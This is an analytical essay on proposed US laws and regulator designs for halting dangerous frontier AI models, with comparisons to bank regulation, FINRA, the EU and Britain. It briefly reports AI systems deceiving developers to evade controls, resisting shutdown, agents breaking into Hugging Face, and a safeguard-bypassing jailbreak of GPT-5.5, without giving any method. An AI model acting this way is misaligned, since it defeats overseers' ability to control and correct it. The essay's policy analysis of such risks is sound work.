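Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its emergency power is the most fully developed of any of the bills. To use it, the Commerce Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The definition includes no probability or test score, so the Secretary would have to judge how close a danger is.

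The Secretary would hear about many events that fall short of this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. A Secretary could therefore have many warnings about a model and still say that the risk was not imminent. Bank supervisors were in a similar position before 2008, when they had troubled banks on their watch lists but no duty to act.

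The penalties seem strong enough to make a developer obey an order. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes bills, civil penalties run up to $10 million per violation per day, and willfully breaking an emergency order carries up to ten years in prison. The prison term matters because executives would serve it themselves, whereas a rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

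The AI Kill Switch Act gives its emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system offered to others is covered only if it also earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A newly released model has no earnings from the previous year, so the Secretary might have no power over it unless officials counted it as a version of an older system. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release.

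Defying an emergency order under this bill could cost a developer $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year. That far exceeds the $500 million threshold that brings a system under the bill, but a system with revenue several times the yearly penalty could stay profitable while its developer ignored the order.

Support for a power to block releases extends beyond these sponsors. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, wants an office that could block releases, according to Gadinis. Lau and colleagues reported that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

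### A department that issues permits

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. They would also need a permit from the department to work on advanced AI at all, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, and the department's Secretary would have complete access to their data centers and computer systems.

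It is unclear which systems the ban would cover. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, instead lists abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorization and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these abilities were enough, the ban might already cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

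The pause changes what happens if officials do nothing. Under the other bills, a developer can carry on until a Secretary acts, so a president can protect it by making sure nobody acts. Under the pause, the developer must stop until the department acts. Bank regulation takes the same approach by requiring regulators to close a failing bank unless two agencies agree to wait.

A president could, however, make the pause meaningless or permanent. The Secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could move the threshold at any time. A president who favored the industry could appoint a Secretary to set it above every existing model, much as thrift regulators in the 1980s rescued insolvent firms by changing the definition of capital. One who disliked the industry could leave the department without staff, so that even careful developers could not earn a permit and the pause would never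 end.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, also wants an independent AI safety agency, along with a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Crowell & Moring reported that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of this until Congress sets up federal safeguards, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. If the Supreme Court's reasoning applies to El-Sayed's agency, the agency would not be independent in practice.

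### A commission and a president's promise

Sunstein's proposed commission could investigate developers, require regular reports, write rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", which would "probably" be subject to court review. This trigger is wider than the FRONTIER Act's because the word "or" would let the commission act against a catastrophe that was not imminent. Sunstein did not decide whether the commission should license developers or be funded by fees from them, and he called all his notes tentative.

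Sunstein prefers an independent commission in principle but thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to create one. He proposes instead that the president announce a policy of dismissing members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the policy, but Sunstein thinks it could still matter.

The promise might hold if breaking it embarrassed the president. In the earlier worked example, an official who expected an agency's head to issue three unwelcome orders gained 12 by dismissing her and lost 10 through bad headlines and a Senate fight. Losing another 3 for breaking a public promise would be enough to change his mind. The promise is easiest to make and most likely to last when the president expects few unwelcome orders, which is when the commission least needs it. It also would not bind his successor, and President Trump shows no sign of wanting to make it. In September he wrote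 that AI's only necessary guardrail was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", a remark Gadinis quotes.

### Private rules under public supervision

In April, Thomas (2026) proposed in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that AI developers be regulated by a body modeled on FINRA, which every firm that trades securities for customers in the United States must join. FINRA's members fund it, and it spends about $1.3 billion a year writing rules, inspecting firms and punishing violations. It can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it permanently. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules, and a punished firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Thomas's main reason for copying this model is that a developer that takes extra care alone is at a competitive disadvantage. Mandatory membership would hold all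 developers to the same rules. A statute would also have to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Google adopted the idea in June, and Hassabis published his own version on 14 July. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, but it does not yet exist.

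Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar regulator, which Bessent had helped to develop. Thomas wrote that the regulator would report to the SEC, but Gadinis wrote that it would report to a Treasury official. The SEC has far more experience supervising private regulators than the Treasury does, but it has no staff who can test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

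In his second article, in July, Thomas answered many of the questions these plans leave open. His proposed authority would cover anyone with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its board would have two or three more independent governors than governors elected by industry members. Staff paid about $1 million a year would examine developers' work, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. Even models meant only for a developer's own use would have to pass safety tests, so the requirement would cover the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the authority.

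The supervisor would be a federal agency built from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Thomas found a drawback in each alternative, such as the Energy Department's lack of a regulatory culture. He did not count formal independence in an agency's favor, since the president could now dismiss its head anyway.

The supervisor would approve every rule and could order the private body to propose one on a given subject by a deadline. If the body failed, the supervisor would write the rule itself. Industry would probably rather write its own rules than have officials write them, so Thomas expects this threat to keep the body working.

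### How far a private board escapes the president

In Thomas's design, only the board could dismiss its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. The governors of a private nonprofit are not federal officials, so the June rulings do not clearly apply to them.

A private board could also start a case without anyone's permission, whereas a judge has to wait for an official to ask. In the earlier worked example, a developer was careful once it thought it had a one-in-three chance of being stopped. Suppose a private board stops 90% of racing developers and the supervisor lets half of those off on appeal. Racing developers then have a 45% chance of being stopped, so they become careful. If the supervisor lets two thirds off, the chance falls to 30% and they race. The president's official can still overrule the board, but only one decision at a time and with reasons that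 a court can examine.

But the Constitution limits the power such a board can have. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give binding government power to private parties unless a public agency keeps control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a new coal law under which private boards only proposed prices and a federal commission could approve or change them.

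Courts still disagree about how much control a government agency must have over a private authority. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law on horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could not alter a private authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, and another appeals court then upheld the law. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI authority that tried to shut down a developer before a government agency had reviewed the decision would face the same objection, though refusing to approve a model not yet on sale would change less for the developer.

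This may be why Thomas moved the strongest powers. In his April proposal, a private body could suspend a released model on its own and, in extreme cases, bar a company from operating. In the July version, that body handled examinations and lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and left suspensions and large fines mainly to the supervisor. An official whom the president can dismiss would therefore decide whether to withdraw a model that customers already rely on. The private body, which is insulated from politics, would act mainly before release, when intervening is easiest for the government and politicians are least likely to back down.

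The board's independence could also fail in court. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects companies' auditors, as a private nonprofit in 2002, but the SEC appointed its members. In a 2010 Supreme Court case, both sides agreed that the accounting board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court struck down part of its members' protection from dismissal. Thomas's supervisor could veto new governors but would not appoint them, which should help the proposed board in court. The first governors are a weak point, because Congress would have to name them in the statute or create a committee to choose them.

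The reasoning in the 2026 case on the Federal Trade Commission makes a challenge to the board more likely. If enforcing a law against private companies is always executive power, a developer punished by the board can argue that the board uses that power without answering to the president. FINRA has survived for years under the present rules, so a court might not accept that argument. But the more the board could do without the supervisor, the stronger the argument would be.

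### The risk of capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is meant to control. This risk looks greater for AI than for stockbroking, because FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, all rich and influential. The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three specialists including the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer and a former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, compares industry funding with credit ratings before 2008, when the companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. It also warns of "composition drift", in which public members of a board develop conflicts of interest over time.

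Thomas replied that rivals would watch each other, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and so somebody always gains from enforcing it. This seems right for a rule that one company breaks, but not for a danger that all the leading models share. If every developer had to withdraw its best model, they would all want the same lenient interpretation.

Thomas's method of choosing independent governors also gives industry influence beyond its share of seats. A candidate would need a majority among the industry governors as well as among the independent ones. On a board with five industry governors and eight independents, three industry votes could block anyone known for being strict. Thomas wants this rule so that developers will respect the independent governors, and it would also keep out ideologues of every kind. A safer version might let industry reject only a limited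 number of candidates for each seat.

The Council on Foreign Relations article instead proposes that companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funds would pay the people who define what "safe" means. This would protect the standard from capture, but it leaves open who would supply the neutral funds each year if Congress did not. The article also raises a problem that FINRA has never had. A body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies, so it would need close ties to the intelligence agencies, and those ties would give the president another way to influence it.

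Thomas acknowledged that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same high salaries, industry funding and fast procedures as a private regulator. He still favored a private regulator because, in practice, Congress has repeatedly given these features to private regulators and never to an agency. Even without a new statute, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal departments could buy only from those that followed its standards. A body set up this way could start work quickly, but a developer that did not need federal contracts could ignore it.

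### Auditors in place of an agency

Gadinis started from the same court ruling and concluded that Congress should not create an AI regulator. Every current proposal, including Bessent's, would leave authority with an official whom the president can dismiss. Gadinis argues that developers already do much of the work of regulation through published safety frameworks, outside testing and internal review. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. He thinks developers still lack a written standard and independent auditors who check that each company followed it.

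His model is the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write them, and for about 25 years it worked much like a club. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

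This would protect the standard from a president better than any agency could. But the accounting board owes its independence partly to a credible threat from a public authority. Gadinis recounts that it changed only after the SEC refused to recognize the club's rules. Auditors also cannot halt anything, so if a developer fails an audit and releases its model anyway, someone with legal power still has to stop it. In the United States, that person would probably answer to the president. Auditing therefore could not replace a step-in authority, but it would make one harder to ignore because everyone could see the failed audit.

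The FRONTIER Act already combines the two approaches. It would license private verification organizations to audit the largest developers, while the Commerce Secretary would keep the emergency power. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal law in June. Anthropic wants Congress to define the power to block unsafe releases. Thomas noted that Anthropic's framework would use a combination of financial tests, instead of computing power alone, to decide which developers the law covered.

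Anthropic's preferred trigger may be quite narrow. A Futurism headline claimed that the company was secretly lobbying for a law that would let the government shut down a model only if it was poised to kill more than 50 people. California's law on frontier AI uses the same number in its definition of catastrophic risk. If the headline is accurate, the limit would give developers a much stronger assurance than they had in June, because Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreak exposed only minor flaws. It would also require officials to predict deaths before acting, and a developer with better information than the government could dispute every prediction.

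### Who holds the power in Europe and Britain

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had this power under the AI Act since August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models and require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

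The commissioners are better protected from political pressure than any American official who might hold such a power. EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can remove the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote. But commissioners are politicians who also negotiate trade with Washington, so, unlike an agency with one task, they have reasons to spare American companies. Their power also covers only the EU market, and a developer with most of its customers elsewhere can do without that market.

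Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, examine models by agreement with developers, but the institute has no power to step in or block a release. Gadinis points out that it received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a method that got around the model's safeguards on all kinds of requests, and published the result. Such reports can embarrass a developer or alert other governments.

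### No proposal for a conservator

None of the American proposals would let an authority run a frontier developer. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest in severity. Its new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Companies that broke the law could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", a legal action to dissolve them permanently.

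This is closer to receivership than to conservatorship, but without the buyer that usually takes over a failed bank's customers. The bill's summary does not identify anyone who would keep hospitals and public offices supplied while a dissolved developer's systems went offline. An official would hesitate to use a penalty with that effect, and the largest developers could anticipate this. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would at least have the Secretary consider moving dependent operations to a backup system and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

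Senator Hawley's bill would only have officials study nationalization. A separate bill from Sanders would give the government a 50% stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares. He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

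Ownership of this kind isn't a step-in power, because no event triggers it, and it might weaken one. Annual payments of $1,000 to about 340 million people come to $340 billion. If an order to halt a leading model cut the fund's value by 5%, the fund would lose about the same amount. Officials who already hesitate to anger a model's users would then also have to explain smaller checks to every voter.

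### The incoming Democratic majorities

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

Democrats don't yet agree on a bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) listed the leading ideas as safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and a "kill switch", with no clear consensus on which could become law. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee to bring the work together. Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has promised an "ambitious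 AI agenda" for January but has not taken a position on the committee. House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel there to protect their jurisdiction. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposes the special committee but told reporters he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

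The FRONTIER Act, the most advanced bipartisan bill, may be losing its Republican support. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November, Lau and colleagues reported. Her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on auditing and incident reporting. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, also rejects a federal law that limits what states may do. He wants the outgoing Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in its last weeks.

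State law is the obvious thing to bargain with. Thomas argued in April that the industry can't get a single national standard without votes from lawmakers who want safety rules, and that these lawmakers can't get enforceable rules if the industry blocks them. Trahan's rewrite offers developers less of what they want, which makes such a deal harder.

Any deal would also have to involve Trump. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House's March framework. The framework covers children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI, so it offers little help in designing a power to halt a model.

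The veto also favors designs that give the authority the least independence from the president. Trump would give up little control under a law that gave an emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, because he could still decide when the Secretary used it. He would have more reason to resist the FRONTIER Act's clause against improvised restrictions like those of June 2026. That clause is probably the most valuable part of the bill for careful developers, and it may be the first thing negotiators give up to get his signature.
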